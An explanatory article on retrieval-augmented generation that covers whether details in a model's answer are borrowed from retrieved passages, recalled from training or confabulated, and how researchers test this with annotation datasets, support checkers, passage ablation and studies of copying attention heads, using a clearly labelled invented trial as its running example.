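# When retrieval-augmented language models borrow from retrieved documents and when they add unsupported details

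## Where the details in a retrieval-augmented answer can come from

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step finds relevant documents and places text from them in a language model's prompt before the model answers a question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the method its name. Without retrieval, a model trained on public text has no information about events after its training ended or about a company's private files. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, calls RAG the default way of adapting a model to such recent or private information.

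Retrieved documents add to what the model learned in training but do not replace it. A single sentence in an answer can therefore contain a number from a document, a date from training and a name that comes from neither. All three are stated with the same confidence, so a reader cannot tell from the wording where each came from.

### Search, prompt, generation

Before anyone asks a question, the system cuts its documents into short pieces and indexes them. Lewis and colleagues, for example, cut Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word pieces. When a question arrives, a retriever scores the pieces against it and returns the closest matches. Many systems add a second model that reorders the matches and keeps the best few.

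The system then puts the chosen pieces of documents in the prompt next to the question, where each piece is called a passage. Some more invasive designs write the retrieved text into the model's weights, but Tang and colleagues treat adding it to the prompt as the norm, since this works with any model that can take a longer prompt. In newer "agentic" systems, the model itself decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop.

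Last comes generation, one token at a time. A token is a unit from the model's fixed vocabulary: a short word, part of a longer one, a punctuation mark, a digit or a few digits. At each step the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, given all the text so far. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Lewis and colleagues write the probability of the next token as

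$$p_\theta(y_i \mid x, z, y_{1:i-1})$$

where *x* is the question, *z* is the retrieved text, and the *y* terms are the tokens of the answer so far. The subscript *θ* stands for the model's trained weights, which they call its parametric memory. The term now covers whatever a model can produce from those weights without any document, and the answer it gives to a question with no passages in the prompt is its closed-book answer.

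The formula gives a single probability that depends on both the retrieved passage *z* and the model's trained parameters *θ*. If 412 is a likely next token, that may be because a passage contains it, because training texts put it near the same trial name, or both, and a reader can't tell which from the probability alone.

Language models differ in how they split numbers into tokens. Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026), in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, report that Qwen models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models have a separate token for every number of up to three digits. A patient count of 412 is therefore one token for a newer Llama model and three for a Qwen model. A figure like 0.74 takes several tokens in both, and the answer can depart from the retrieved passage at each one.

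When the search fails, a model may still answer correctly from parametric memory. In the original experiments on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, Lewis and colleagues looked at questions for which no retrieved document contained the answer. Their system still answered 11.8% of them correctly, while a system that could only copy answers from documents would have scored zero. Some of these correct answers may have relied partly on the documents, since a document can hold clues to an answer without stating it.

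### Four origins of a detail

RAG is meant to borrow details from the right passage, meaning that a detail appears in the answer because a passage about the right subject contained it. A match between the answer and the passage is evidence that the passage caused the detail to appear, but it isn't proof.

A model can also borrow from the wrong passage, or attach a borrowed detail to the wrong thing. *Competency Questions as Executable Plans* (2026), a study of automatic storytelling about the 1985 Live Aid concerts, describes answers that combined two database records. One record concerned a set performed in Philadelphia, and the other concerned a separate appearance at two venues made possible by a Concorde flight. The model told them as one continuous story, which no source supported even though each fragment had a source.

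A detail is recalled when it comes from the model's parametric memory, whether or not a passage also contains it. The remaining possibility is confabulation, in which the model makes up a plausible detail and states it as fact. Retrieved passages can influence the made-up detail even when they do not contain it. In an error study by Leung and colleagues, discussed below, a user asked which stock exchange a company called Retail Emporium traded on. The documents did not contain the answer, but some irrelevant passages mentioned New York, and the model answered with the New York Stock Exchange.

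*Cross Lingual Transfer in Tulu Legal Comprehension* (2026), a study of legal question answering, makes a similar distinction among garbled answers. It uses "fact substitution" for a specific but wrong detail taken from the retrieved passage and "confabulation" for information found in neither the question nor the passage. Such failures occurred even when the search returned a relevant passage.

A single name can come partly from a retrieved document and partly from the model's memory. Lewis and colleagues built a version of their system that could weight the documents differently for each token, and they tracked those weights as it wrote a quiz clue. When it wrote the word "Sun", the weight on a document mentioning *The Sun Also Rises* was high. After the first token of the title, the weights flattened out, which suggests that the rest no longer depended on any particular document. The researchers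 then gave the words "The Sun" to the same kind of generator without any documents, and it completed the title. The choice of book seems to have come from a document, and memory was enough to complete the title, but the test doesn't show whether the system used memory to do so.

### Truth, support and cause

People who check RAG answers ask whether a detail is true, whether the passages support it, and whether a passage caused it, often using the word "hallucination" for all three questions. Answering the first requires comparing the detail with the world, and answering the second requires comparing it with the passages. Neither comparison answers the third, which depends on what the model would have written if the passages had been different.

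A statement can be true without any support in the retrieved passages, or false but supported by an out-of-date passage. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, separate factuality errors, where the output conflicts with real-world facts or cannot be checked against them, from faithfulness errors, which include departures from the supplied text. Ridder and Schilling (2024), in *The HalluRAG Dataset*, define hallucination by whether a statement has grounds in the training data or the prompt, regardless of whether it is true. From here on, an unsupported detail is one that the passages neither state nor imply, even if it is true.

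Support and cause are easier to confuse because both are called attribution. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, proposed calling a source corroborative if it supports the output and contributive if it influenced the model to produce it. By contributive sources they meant training data, but the distinction also applies to passages in a prompt. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, observe that a citation in a RAG answer implies that the source both supports the answer and influenced it, but that the usual checks test only for support.

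*Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" both when it is given a document stating that the capital is Paris and when it is given one about the capital of Canada instead. The answer must have come from the model's memory in the second case, but in the first it could have come from either memory or the document, and the answer alone doesn't show which.

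### An invented trial

This example and its trials are invented. A user asks a RAG system how many patients took part in LARKMOOR, a trial of a new lung cancer drug, and what the trial found. The search step returns two passages. One gives LARKMOOR's enrollment as 412 patients and its hazard ratio for death as 0.74. The other describes FENWICK, a trial of a similar drug in similar patients, and gives its hazard ratio for death as 0.81.

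The system replies that LARKMOOR enrolled 412 patients in Denmark and Portugal and found a hazard ratio of 0.81, and it adds a registry number. The trial did run in Denmark and Portugal, but neither passage mentions a country. The registry number is in neither passage and does not belong to any trial.

The US National Cancer Institute defines a hazard ratio as a measure of how often an event happens in one group compared with another, over time. A ratio of one means no difference. In LARKMOOR, the ratio of 0.74 means that patients on the drug died at about 74% of the rate in the comparison group, a reduction of 26%. The answer's figure of 0.81 would mean a reduction of 19%. A registry number is the code that a public register gives a trial. ClinicalTrials.gov, the American register, uses the letters NCT followed by eight digits, according to the National Library of Medicine.

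| Detail in the answer | True? | Supported by the passages? | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412 patients | Yes | Yes | Borrowed from the LARKMOOR passage, or recalled |
| Hazard ratio of 0.81 | No | No; the figure is FENWICK's | Borrowed from the wrong passage |
| Denmark and Portugal | Yes | No | Recalled |
| Registry number | No | No | Confabulated |

The hazard ratio shows why support has to be judged for a whole statement. Exact match, the crudest check that Worledge and colleagues describe, tests only whether a piece of the answer occurs word for word in a source. The string "0.81" passes because it does occur, but nothing supports the statement that LARKMOOR had a hazard ratio of 0.81.

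The last column of the table is inferred, and the inferences are more reliable for some rows than others. There are only 50 two-decimal values from 0.50 to 0.99, so a model filling in a plausible hazard ratio could match FENWICK's by chance. A registry number's eight digits allow 100 million combinations, so if the answer had given LARKMOOR's correct number without a passage containing it, the model would very likely have recalled it. The odds of guessing the two countries correctly are somewhere in between.

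The patient count of 412 is true and stated in a passage, but the model may also have known it from training. The answer correctly mentions Denmark and Portugal, which suggests that the model saw LARKMOOR in training, and it may have seen the count there too. If its closed-book answer also gives 412, deleting the passage would leave the number in place. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is named after this situation, in which memory and passage agree and the output doesn't show which one the model relied on.

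Where the model got the number matters in practice. If the trial's publishers correct the count to 398 and the system's owners update the passage, a model that borrowed the number will answer 398, but a model that recalled it may still answer 412.

Researchers can imitate such a correction by editing the passage themselves. Abbas and colleagues did this with six models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Depending on the model, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could classify kept the original value. So models of this size sometimes recall details that the passages also state, but they more often follow the passage, even when they can produce the answer from memory. One model could produce the original value without a passage for 220 claims, but it followed the edited passage in 191 of them. A correct closed-book answer therefore shows only that the model could have recalled the detail.

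### What error taxonomies call these cases

*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors into 16 types according to the stage that caused them: splitting documents, retrieval, reranking or generation. Four of the generation error types apply to the LARKMOOR answer.

The false registry number is fabricated content, meaning information with no basis in the passages or in outside evidence. In their own example, the model said a patient had a history of Parkinson's disease, but the hospital record described a man in general good health before his symptoms began. The hazard ratio is a misinterpretation, meaning a misuse of retrieved content. In their example, a user asked for the sentences of two defendants. The model correctly gave one man's sentence as four years, but it mixed up facts about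 the two men and reported a right of appeal for the other instead of his five-year sentence.

Denmark and Portugal come closest to parametric overreliance, where the model uses its internal knowledge in place of the documents. That knowledge may be factual, so a detail can be true and still get this label because of its source. Abstention failure applies when the system should have declined to answer. If the user had asked for LARKMOOR's registry number and no document contained it, the same invented code would be an abstention failure. Leung and colleagues allow the types to overlap, which is necessary because their own example of parametric overreliance is also an abstention failure. In that example, the model calculated a company's liabilities when the right response was "unable to answer".

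The scheme sorts only wrong answers, so it has no category for a correct 412 that the model recalled from memory. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), which draws its own taxonomy from more than 150 papers, attributes 8.1% of RAG failures to "parametric override", in which the model ignores the passages and answers from memory. It notes that this failure is invisible when the remembered answer is correct, so any count that starts from wrong answers must be too low.

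Leung and colleagues used an automatic classifier to sort 832 wrong answers to English questions about finance, law and medicine. It labelled 178 as misinterpretation, 34 as fabricated content, 6 as abstention failure and 4 as parametric overreliance. Misuse of retrieved text therefore outnumbered fabrication by about five to one. These figures are rough, since the classifier matched human annotators on the error type only 40.3% of the time. The researchers attributed the near absence of parametric overreliance to questions that the model's training was unlikely to have covered. They then improved how the system split its documents and passed more passages to the model. Wrong answers fell from 832 to 534, mostly because the right text reached the prompt more often. Misinterpretation fell only slightly, from 178 to 164, and fabricated content rose from 34 to 53.

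## How studies test whether a detail was borrowed

Researchers test a detail such as LARKMOOR's 412 patients in two ways. They can check whether the passages state the number, which shows only whether it is supported. They can also change the passages and run the model again to see whether the number changes, which tests whether the passages caused the model to give it. The results of this second test are hardest to interpret when the model can produce the number without the passages.

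### Marking unsupported text by hand

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a collection of marked answers that researchers still use to test automatic checkers. The collection contains 17,790 answers, one from each of six models of the time, including GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2, to each of 2,965 prompts. The prompts asked the models to answer everyday questions using three web passages, describe restaurants and bars using structured records and customer reviews, or summarize news articles. Two annotators marked each answer separately, and a third review followed where they differed considerably. The two annotators agreed 91.8% of the time on whole answers and 78.8% on individual stretches of text, or spans.

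The annotators gave each marked span one of four labels: evident conflict, subtle conflict, evident baseless information, or subtle baseless information. A conflict contradicts the source, while baseless information adds to it. According to one passage, 3D ultrasounds work best between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy, and the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. A model wrote that the best pictures come between 20 and 32 weeks, which the annotators marked as an evident conflict. In another case, a customer praised a restaurant's happy hour, and the model added that it ran daily from 4 pm to 7 pm. The annotators marked those times as subtle baseless information.

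The labels describe how the answer relates to the source text, but they don't identify where a detail came from. The model very probably copied "20 and 32 weeks" from the passage and applied it to the wrong thing, but the span would get the same label if the model had made the numbers up.

Annotators marked at least one span in 43.1% of the answers. The rate was 68.6% for business descriptions, 29.1% for question answering and 29.8% for news summaries. Models differed widely. In question answering, 48 of GPT-4's 989 answers contained a marked span, compared with 510 for the smallest Llama 2 model. Baseless information was much more common than conflict, especially in question answering. All six models are now old, so these rates are out of date.

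Niu and colleagues marked unsupported details even if they might be true, and gave the possibly true ones an extra tag. The tag covers 13.5% of all marked spans and 29% of those in question answering. Some of these details probably came from the models' memory, but the tag is weak evidence of that because a model could have guessed some of them. It would be hard to guess the name of a local officer, which is one of their examples, but easy to guess that a restaurant takes credit cards, which is another.

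Each model answered each prompt only once, with some randomness in the choice of words. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) points out that the same model might leave out the marked detail in most other runs.

The annotators also missed many errors. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a second round of marking on 408 of the answers raised the number of marked spans from 86 to 865. The researchers then rechecked 2,675 answers, nearly the whole test portion of the collection. They used a language model to label the answers, and two of them reviewed each of the 1,546 answers where its label differed from the original. The recheck found 1.68 times as many faulty answers as the original annotators had.

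These corrections also suggest that earlier tests may have overcounted automatic checkers' false alarms. In Niu and colleagues' test, GPT-4 Turbo flagged 97.9% of the answers that annotators had marked, but annotators had marked only 46.9% of the answers it flagged. Some of the other answers it flagged may have contained real errors that the annotators overlooked.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

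Most automatic checkers test for entailment. A text entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the text is. Since one sentence can mix supported and unsupported details, many checkers first split the answer into claims. RT4CHART, the system that the paper of that name presents, works in four steps:

1. A language model splits each sentence of the answer into claims that make sense on their own. It does not see the passages at this stage, so they cannot influence how it words the claims.
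2. The system cuts the passages into overlapping windows, by default 25 sentences long. For each window, a model judges whether the text entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither.
3. The model rereads all the passages together and gives the claim a final label.
4. One contradicted or unsupported claim is enough to flag the whole answer.

The paper's example concerns a free trial of a subscription. Three sentences in the documents state that only the free-trial plan qualifies for an extension, that only new users who verify their identity are eligible, and that eligible users may request one seven-day extension. The answer claims that verified new users can extend the free trial once by seven days. This follows from the three sentences combined, but no single window in the example contains all three, so the second step finds no support and the third step corrects the mistake. The answer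 also claims that the trial includes priority email support, which the documents don't mention, and both steps find this claim unsupported.

A check like this should catch the hazard ratio of 0.81 in the LARKMOOR answer, because the passage gives 0.74. The patient count would pass whether it came from the passage or from the model's training.

### Matching numbers, names and identifiers

Specifics are simpler to check because a program can look them up. In *VERITYGATE* (2026), models explain structured records about payment cards, and a program compares every identifier they cite with those in the records. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cited a nonexistent identifier once per 150 explanations, and GPT-4o mini did so six times. The check requires no judgment, so it would catch a made-up registry number like LARKMOOR's. But because it requires an exact match, a model that writes "Amex Blue Cash" fails if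 the record uses the code "amex-bcp".

Other matchers allow for different ways of writing the same thing. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) uses one to look for facts changed by tools that rewrite AI text to sound human. The matcher compares numbers by value, so 1.9 billion matches 1,900 million, and it treats a surname or a standard acronym as a match for the full name. An AI annotator reviewed a sample of the results, judged 26 of the 31 flagged changes to be real, and found two changes that the matcher had missed.

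Matching by value, like exact match, still accepts LARKMOOR's false hazard ratio. Requiring the same type of number would not help, since FENWICK's 0.81 is also a hazard ratio for death. The program would have to determine which trial each number belongs to, which is again a question of entailment.

### How often automatic checkers are wrong

The RT4CHART paper compared its system with four others on the corrected *RAGTruth* labels. Precision is the share of flagged answers that contain a fault, and recall is the share of faulty answers that the checker flags.

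| Checker | Precision, 408 answers | Recall, 408 answers | Precision, 2,675 answers | Recall, 2,675 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT4CHART | 84.5% | 71.8% | 78.1% | 92.0% |
| Vectara | 100% | 26.9% | 89.4% | 60.8% |
| Lettuce | 92.1% | 23.3% | 90.7% | 54.5% |
| MetaQA | 94.1% | 21.6% | 85.3% | 10.2% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 84.3% | 14.3% | 100% | 16.7% |

On the 408 answers with the most thorough marking, the four rival systems each missed more than 70% of the faulty answers. A flag from one of them is therefore good evidence of a fault, but the absence of a flag is only weak evidence that an answer is sound. The comparison may favor RT4CHART, since RT4CHART's developers ran the tests and had to adapt three of the rivals to a task they were not designed for. RT4CHART's results also depend on the language model it uses. Replacing the small GPT-4o mini with GLM-4.7 raised recall to 98.3% and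 99.2% on the two sets but lowered precision to 80.8% and 66.3%.

Checkers look much more accurate when they are tested on artificial errors. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained a checker on several collections and measured its F1 score, an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low. The checker scored 99.6% on a collection in which a model had been told to insert errors, but between 66% and 69% on collections of errors that models had made without being told to.

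Many studies now use a general-purpose model instead of a specialized checker to judge support. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, compared GPT-4o with human judges on 6,742 pairs of an answer sentence and the passage it cited. GPT-4o and the human judge gave the same grade (full, partial or no support) in 56% of cases. GPT-4o was more lenient, finding no support in 1,211 pairs, compared with 2,338 for the human judges. On another 4,165 pairs, the human judges saw GPT-4o's grade before giving their own, and agreement rose to 72%. Some of the rise may be due to judges deferring to the grade they had already seen.

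When GPT-4o and a human judge disagreed, either could be wrong. Another person regraded 537 of the disputed pairs without relying on either grade, and matched GPT-4o about half the time and the original human judge about a third of the time. Thakur and colleagues then looked at individual mistakes. GPT-4o sometimes graded a sentence as partially supported because the passage had a similar theme, even though the passage supported none of it. Human judges sometimes overlooked a supporting statement in the middle of a passage. They also occasionally graded a sentence as fully supported when the passage offered no support. The researchers suspect that these judges were relying on their own memory of the topic instead of the passage, which the models under study also do.

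Newer models agree with people more often. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which tests whether models can back up clinical claims with quotations, two annotators graded 70 pairs of claim and quotation. One agreed with the judge model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, on 91.4% of the pairs and the other on 88.6%, while the annotators agreed with each other on 91.4%. In every disagreement with an annotator, the judge model gave the lower grade. *LEMON* (2026), which used Qwen2.5-32B to mark answers in the style of *RAGTruth*, likewise reports that the model mostly erred by flagging too much.

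*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared three judge models with two annotators on about 100 claims each. Agreement ranged from 80.4% for Grok 4.1 Fast with one annotator to 95.0% for Gemini 3 Flash with the other. Gemini missed none of the 46 unsupported claims that the second annotator identified. However, the researchers had chosen equal numbers of claims that Gemini had accepted and rejected, so it might miss more in ordinary use. If a judge accepts most claims, even a low error rate among the accepted ones can leave many unsupported claims undetected.

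A current model can judge whether a source supports a claim about as consistently as a person can, at least when both are short. Even a better judge could not determine whether the retrieved document caused a detail to appear in the answer.

### Changing the passages and running the model again

To learn whether a passage caused a detail, a researcher has to see what the model writes without that passage. The simplest test is to delete the passage and ask the question again. If 412 disappears from the answer, the passage made a difference.

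Deletion removes more than the number, though. It also takes away the trial's name, the drug, the topic and a block of text. Perhaps the model remembered the count all along and needed the rest of the passage as a reminder. Other changes to the passage remove less, and comparing them narrows down what mattered:

| Change to the passage | What stays the same | What a changed answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
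| Delete it | The question and other passages | Something in the passage mattered |
| Replace it with an unrelated passage | The amount of text | The content mattered, and not just the presence of a passage |
| Shuffle its words | The vocabulary | The statement mattered, beyond the words in it |
| Swap one detail, such as 412 for 398 | Nearly everything | That detail mattered |

Paraphrasing a passage changes its wording but keeps its meaning, so the answer should stay the same if the model relied on that meaning.

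A single rerun is weak evidence when the model picks its words with some randomness, because 412 might have disappeared by chance. Researchers therefore repeat each condition many times, use many questions, or calculate the probability that the model assigns to the original answer.

Deleting passages one at a time can fail to detect borrowing when two passages contain the same detail. If both state the number 412, the model can still get it from one when the other is deleted, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that neither passage mattered.

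### ContextCite: many random deletions

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that randomly deletes many parts of the context at once, usually sentences, and then works out how much each part contributed to the response. The method starts with a question *Q*, a context *C* of *d* sentences, and the response *R* that the model gave with the full context.

First, the method draws a random list *v* of *d* zeros and ones and deletes every sentence that has a zero. It then calculates how probable the original response would be with the remaining sentences:

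$$f(v) = p(R \mid \text{Ablate}(C, v), Q)$$

The model doesn't write a new answer here. It only scores the old one, which takes a single pass through the model.

Next, the method converts this probability to a logit:

$$g(v) = \log \frac{f(v)}{1 - f(v)}$$

A probability must stay between 0 and 1, but a sum of contributions from many sentences can be any number. A logit can also be any number, so it suits a sum better. The exact wording of a long response has a tiny probability, so its logit is almost the same as the logarithm of that probability.

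After repeating this for *n* random lists, the method fits a linear model to the results:

$$g(v) \approx b + w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \dots + w_d v_d$$

Each weight *w* estimates how much the logit rises when that sentence is present, and it serves as the sentence's score. The method chooses the weights with LASSO, a form of regression that minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(g(v_i) - b - \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j v_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{d} |w_j|$$

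The first part measures how badly the linear model fits. The second part penalizes large weights, which pushes most of them to zero. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) explains that this penalty suits the problem because a model often relies on only a few sources for a given piece of text, and that it lets the method work with fewer deletions than there are sources. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. With 32 random deletions, the method traced the response mainly to two of those sentences.

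The method can also score one phrase of a response by calculating the probability of that phrase given everything the model wrote before it. Suppose the model would write "412" with a probability of 0.8 when the LARKMOOR sentence is present and 0.3 when it is absent, whatever else is deleted. The logits are 1.39 and −0.85, so the sentence's weight would be about 2.2, or slightly less because of the penalty.

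Random deletion helps when two sentences state the same detail. If both state 412, both are deleted in about a quarter of the runs, which lowers the probability of 412 in those runs, so both sentences get some of the credit. Deleting one sentence at a time would miss this because the other sentence would still state 412. This method also needs one pass per sentence. *AttriBoT* (2024) speeds it up, partly by using a smaller model as a stand-in, but finds that smaller stand-ins reproduce the original model's scores less accurately.

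Unlike a support checker, ContextCite can find the source of a mistake. Nothing in the passages supports a hazard ratio of 0.81 for LARKMOOR, so a search for supporting text would find nothing. But if the model took the figure from the FENWICK passage, deleting that passage should make "0.81" much less likely, and FENWICK's sentence should get a high score. If the model recalled Denmark and Portugal, no sentence should get a high score for them.

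The scores are harder to interpret when the model has also memorized the information in a passage. If the model would write 412 almost as readily without the LARKMOOR sentence, the sentence's score is close to zero whether or not the model used it. Random deletion can't show which happened, because nobody can delete the memory along with the passage.

### When the passage and the model's memory agree

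*The Attribution Blind Spot*, by Yu and colleagues, argues formally that an observer who can record only the question, the passages and the answer cannot always tell whether a model read the answer from a passage or recalled it. If the two mechanisms produce the same records equally often, any statistic calculated from those records will be the same for both, so it cannot reveal which one is at work.

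To make the choice visible, Yu and colleagues created disagreements. They selected questions to which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave a particular answer without any passage, and then supplied passages that stated a different answer. They compared six kinds of passage on the same 113 questions:

| Passage | Model kept its remembered answer | Model gave the conflicting answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
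| Agrees with the remembered answer | 99.1% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| States a conflicting answer | 31.0% | 63.7% | 5.3% |
| Conflicting passage, paraphrased | 34.5% | 64.6% | 0.9% |
| Conflicting passage, words shuffled | 60.2% | 31.9% | 8.0% |
| Unrelated passage of matched length | 88.5% | 7.1% | 4.4% |
| Evidence for both answers | 64.6% | 7.1% | 28.3% |

When given the unrelated passage as a baseline, the model gave the "conflicting" answer 7.1% of the time, so the conflicting passage raised the rate by 56.6 percentage points, to 63.7%. Paraphrasing the conflicting passage made almost no difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the passage's content rather than its exact wording.

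Shuffling the words halved the rate to 31.9%, still 24.8 points above the baseline. More than two-fifths of the passage's effect therefore remained even though the shuffled words no longer stated anything. A model can pick up an answer from the words in a passage without a sentence that links them, so a detail that matches a word in a passage may depend little on what the passage stated. With 113 questions, each percentage is uncertain by several points, but chance cannot easily explain the wide gaps between the conflicting, shuffled and unrelated passages.

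The rates also depend on the questions and passages. On a second collection, ConflictQA, the same model gave the conflicting answer 94.2% of the time.

Yu and colleagues then looked inside the model for signs of which answer it would give. At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. They compared the hidden states for a conflicting passage and an agreeing one, measuring the size of the difference and how far the state had moved along the direction in which such differences varied most.

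Size predicted whether the model followed the passage far better than movement along the direction did. Each signal's score is how often it would correctly rank a random pair of cases, one where the model followed the passage and one where it kept its own answer. Guessing gives 0.5. On 112 clear choices from the first collection, size scored 0.960, ContextCite 0.868 and movement along the direction 0.593.

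The order reversed when the researchers tried to change the model's choice. On 110 questions where the model had kept its remembered answer despite a conflicting passage, they altered its hidden states without changing the prompt. Pushing the states along the direction switched 24 of the answers to the passage's version. An equally strong push based on size alone switched none, and it lowered accuracy with agreeing passages to 70.1%, compared with 97.8% for the push along the direction.

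An internal signal can predict very well whether a model will follow a passage, even if changing that signal is not a good way to make the model follow it. Researchers still have to intervene on such a signal before calling it a cause. Yu and colleagues trained and tested their measurements on cases where the passage and the model's memory disagree, so they do not claim to have found where an answer came from when the two agree.

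The researchers also tried to detect whether a model had seen a text in training. They used five small Pythia models, whose exact training data is known. Movement along a direction fitted for this purpose scored between 0.505 and 0.510, about the same as guessing.

### An invented calculation

Suppose a researcher asks a RAG system for LARKMOOR's patient count 100 times in each of three conditions. The numbers here are invented.

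| Condition | Answers giving 412 | Answers giving 398 | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage states 412 | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| No passage | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Passage edited to state 398 | 15 | 65 | 20 |

The 80 answers in the first row match the passage. That establishes support for the number in those answers and nothing more.

In the second row, the model gives 412 without the passage 30 times out of 100. That would be hard to do by guessing, so the number must be in the model's memory. Fewer than 30 of the original 80 answers may have come from memory, though, because Abbas and colleagues' models mostly followed the passage even on claims they could produce without it.

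The first two rows differ by 50 points, give or take about 12 points with 100 answers per condition. This difference is the passage's average effect on how often 412 appears. If the passage never stops the model from giving 412, then 50 of the 80 answers of 412 depended on it. If it sometimes does, as many as 70 could have. Either way, the answers depended on the passage as a whole, which might have helped the model recall a number from training that it couldn't otherwise produce.

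The third row includes 65 answers that a reminder could not have produced. In these answers the model gave 398, a number it never gave without a passage that stated it, so it took the number from the edited text. The researcher can conclude that this model often copies the patient count from a passage, even when the passage contradicts what it remembers.

It is tempting to go one step further and say that 65 of the original 80 answers were borrowed. The counts don't support that. To see why, imagine repeating each of the 100 runs in all three conditions with the same random choices. The runs might then fall into these groups:

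| Number of runs | Passage states 412 | No passage | Passage states 398 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 412 | Other | 398 |
| 15 | 412 | 412 | 398 |
| 15 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| 20 | Other | Other | Other |

These groups add up to the counts above. In the first group, the model gives 412 only when the passage contains it and gives 398 when the passage contains that instead, which is good evidence of borrowing. The 15 runs in the second group are ambiguous. The model may copy from the passage every time, or it may answer from memory and switch to the passage only when it detects a contradiction. Both would produce the same answers in all three conditions, so the answers don't show whether the model borrowed the original 412 or recalled it.

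The answers in the third group may come from recall, but the model could also have taken 412 from the original passage and not used 398 from the edited one because 398 conflicted with what it had learned in training. So anywhere from 50 to 80 of the original answers could have been borrowed, and more runs of the same three conditions would not narrow the range. The edited passage tests what the model does when the passage and its training disagree, but in the original prompt they agreed, and a model may handle the two situations differently.

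Researchers can avoid the problem by asking only about facts that were not in the model's training data. Ridder and Schilling collected sentences from new Wikipedia articles and kept only those whose references dated from February 22, 2024 or later, after the tested models were trained. GPT-4o wrote a question about each sentence, and the models answered it twice, once with the relevant passage and once with text from an unrelated article. A model that answers correctly with the passage either borrowed the answer or guessed it, and its answers with the unrelated text show how often it guesses correctly. The same researcher could test the RAG system on trials published after its model was trained. That would show how reliably the system borrows patient counts that are new to it, but the model had already learned LARKMOOR's count in training.

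## How a model copies from a passage into its answer

If changing 412 to 398 in a passage changes the model's answer from 412 to 398, the model has copied the number from the passage. Researchers have also looked inside models for the components that do the copying.

The models in this research are transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer gives every token in the text a hidden state and passes these states through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two updates. Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, write the hidden state at position *i* after layer *l* as

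$$x_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l-1)} + v_{\text{attn},i}^{(l)} + v_{\text{ffn},i}^{(l)}$$

In each layer, attention heads first update the hidden state at each position with information from earlier positions in the text. A feed-forward network then updates each hidden state separately. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the newest position into a probability for each possible next token.

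### Copying one token

Suppose a passage reads "LARKMOOR enrolled 412 patients" and the model has so far written "LARKMOOR enrolled". In simplified form, copying the number works like this:

1. While the model processes the prompt, attention heads mix information from nearby tokens into each hidden state. The state at "412" comes to include the fact that this number follows "enrolled" and concerns LARKMOOR. The question's words similarly shape the states that come after them.
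2. At the last word written, an attention head compares the current hidden state with the state at every earlier position. Each earlier position gets a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If "412" is the best match, it gets most of the weight.
3. The head collects information from all these positions in proportion to their weights and adds it to the current hidden state. Most of that information now concerns "412".
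4. This raises the probability that 412 comes next. If the model picks it, the process repeats from the new position, where the best match may be "patients".

Researchers say that a head "attends to" the positions to which it gives the most weight.

### Induction heads

The simplest known copying component is the induction head, which Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. It continues repeated patterns. If the text contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B:

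[A][B] ... [A] → [B]

The standard form of this uses two heads. A head in an earlier layer records the preceding token at each position. The induction head, in a later layer, finds a position where that record matches the current token. In the example, the model has just written "enrolled" and the record at "412" is also "enrolled", so the induction head attends to "412".

Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* that this makes copying self-sustaining, since each copied token directs the induction heads to the next token in the passage. They did not examine individual heads to check this.

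Matching on the previous token alone can fail. It finds no match if the passage says "a total of 412 people joined" and the model has written "enrolled". It can also find more than one match. If the passages on LARKMOOR and FENWICK both contain the words "hazard ratio for death of", the model could copy either 0.74 or 0.81, and only the trial's name, earlier in the text, shows which figure is right.

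### Retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for attention heads that copy requested information from anywhere in a long text. They hid a sentence, the "needle", in unrelated text and asked a question that only the needle answered. They made sure the models could not answer from memory.

They counted a token as copied by a head if, while the model was writing that token, the head gave its largest weight to the same token in the needle. A head's retrieval score is the share of the needle that it copied:

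$$\text{retrieval score of head } h = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Here *k* is the set of tokens in the needle and *g* is the set of tokens the head copied. A head that copied nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model, with different needles, text lengths and positions.

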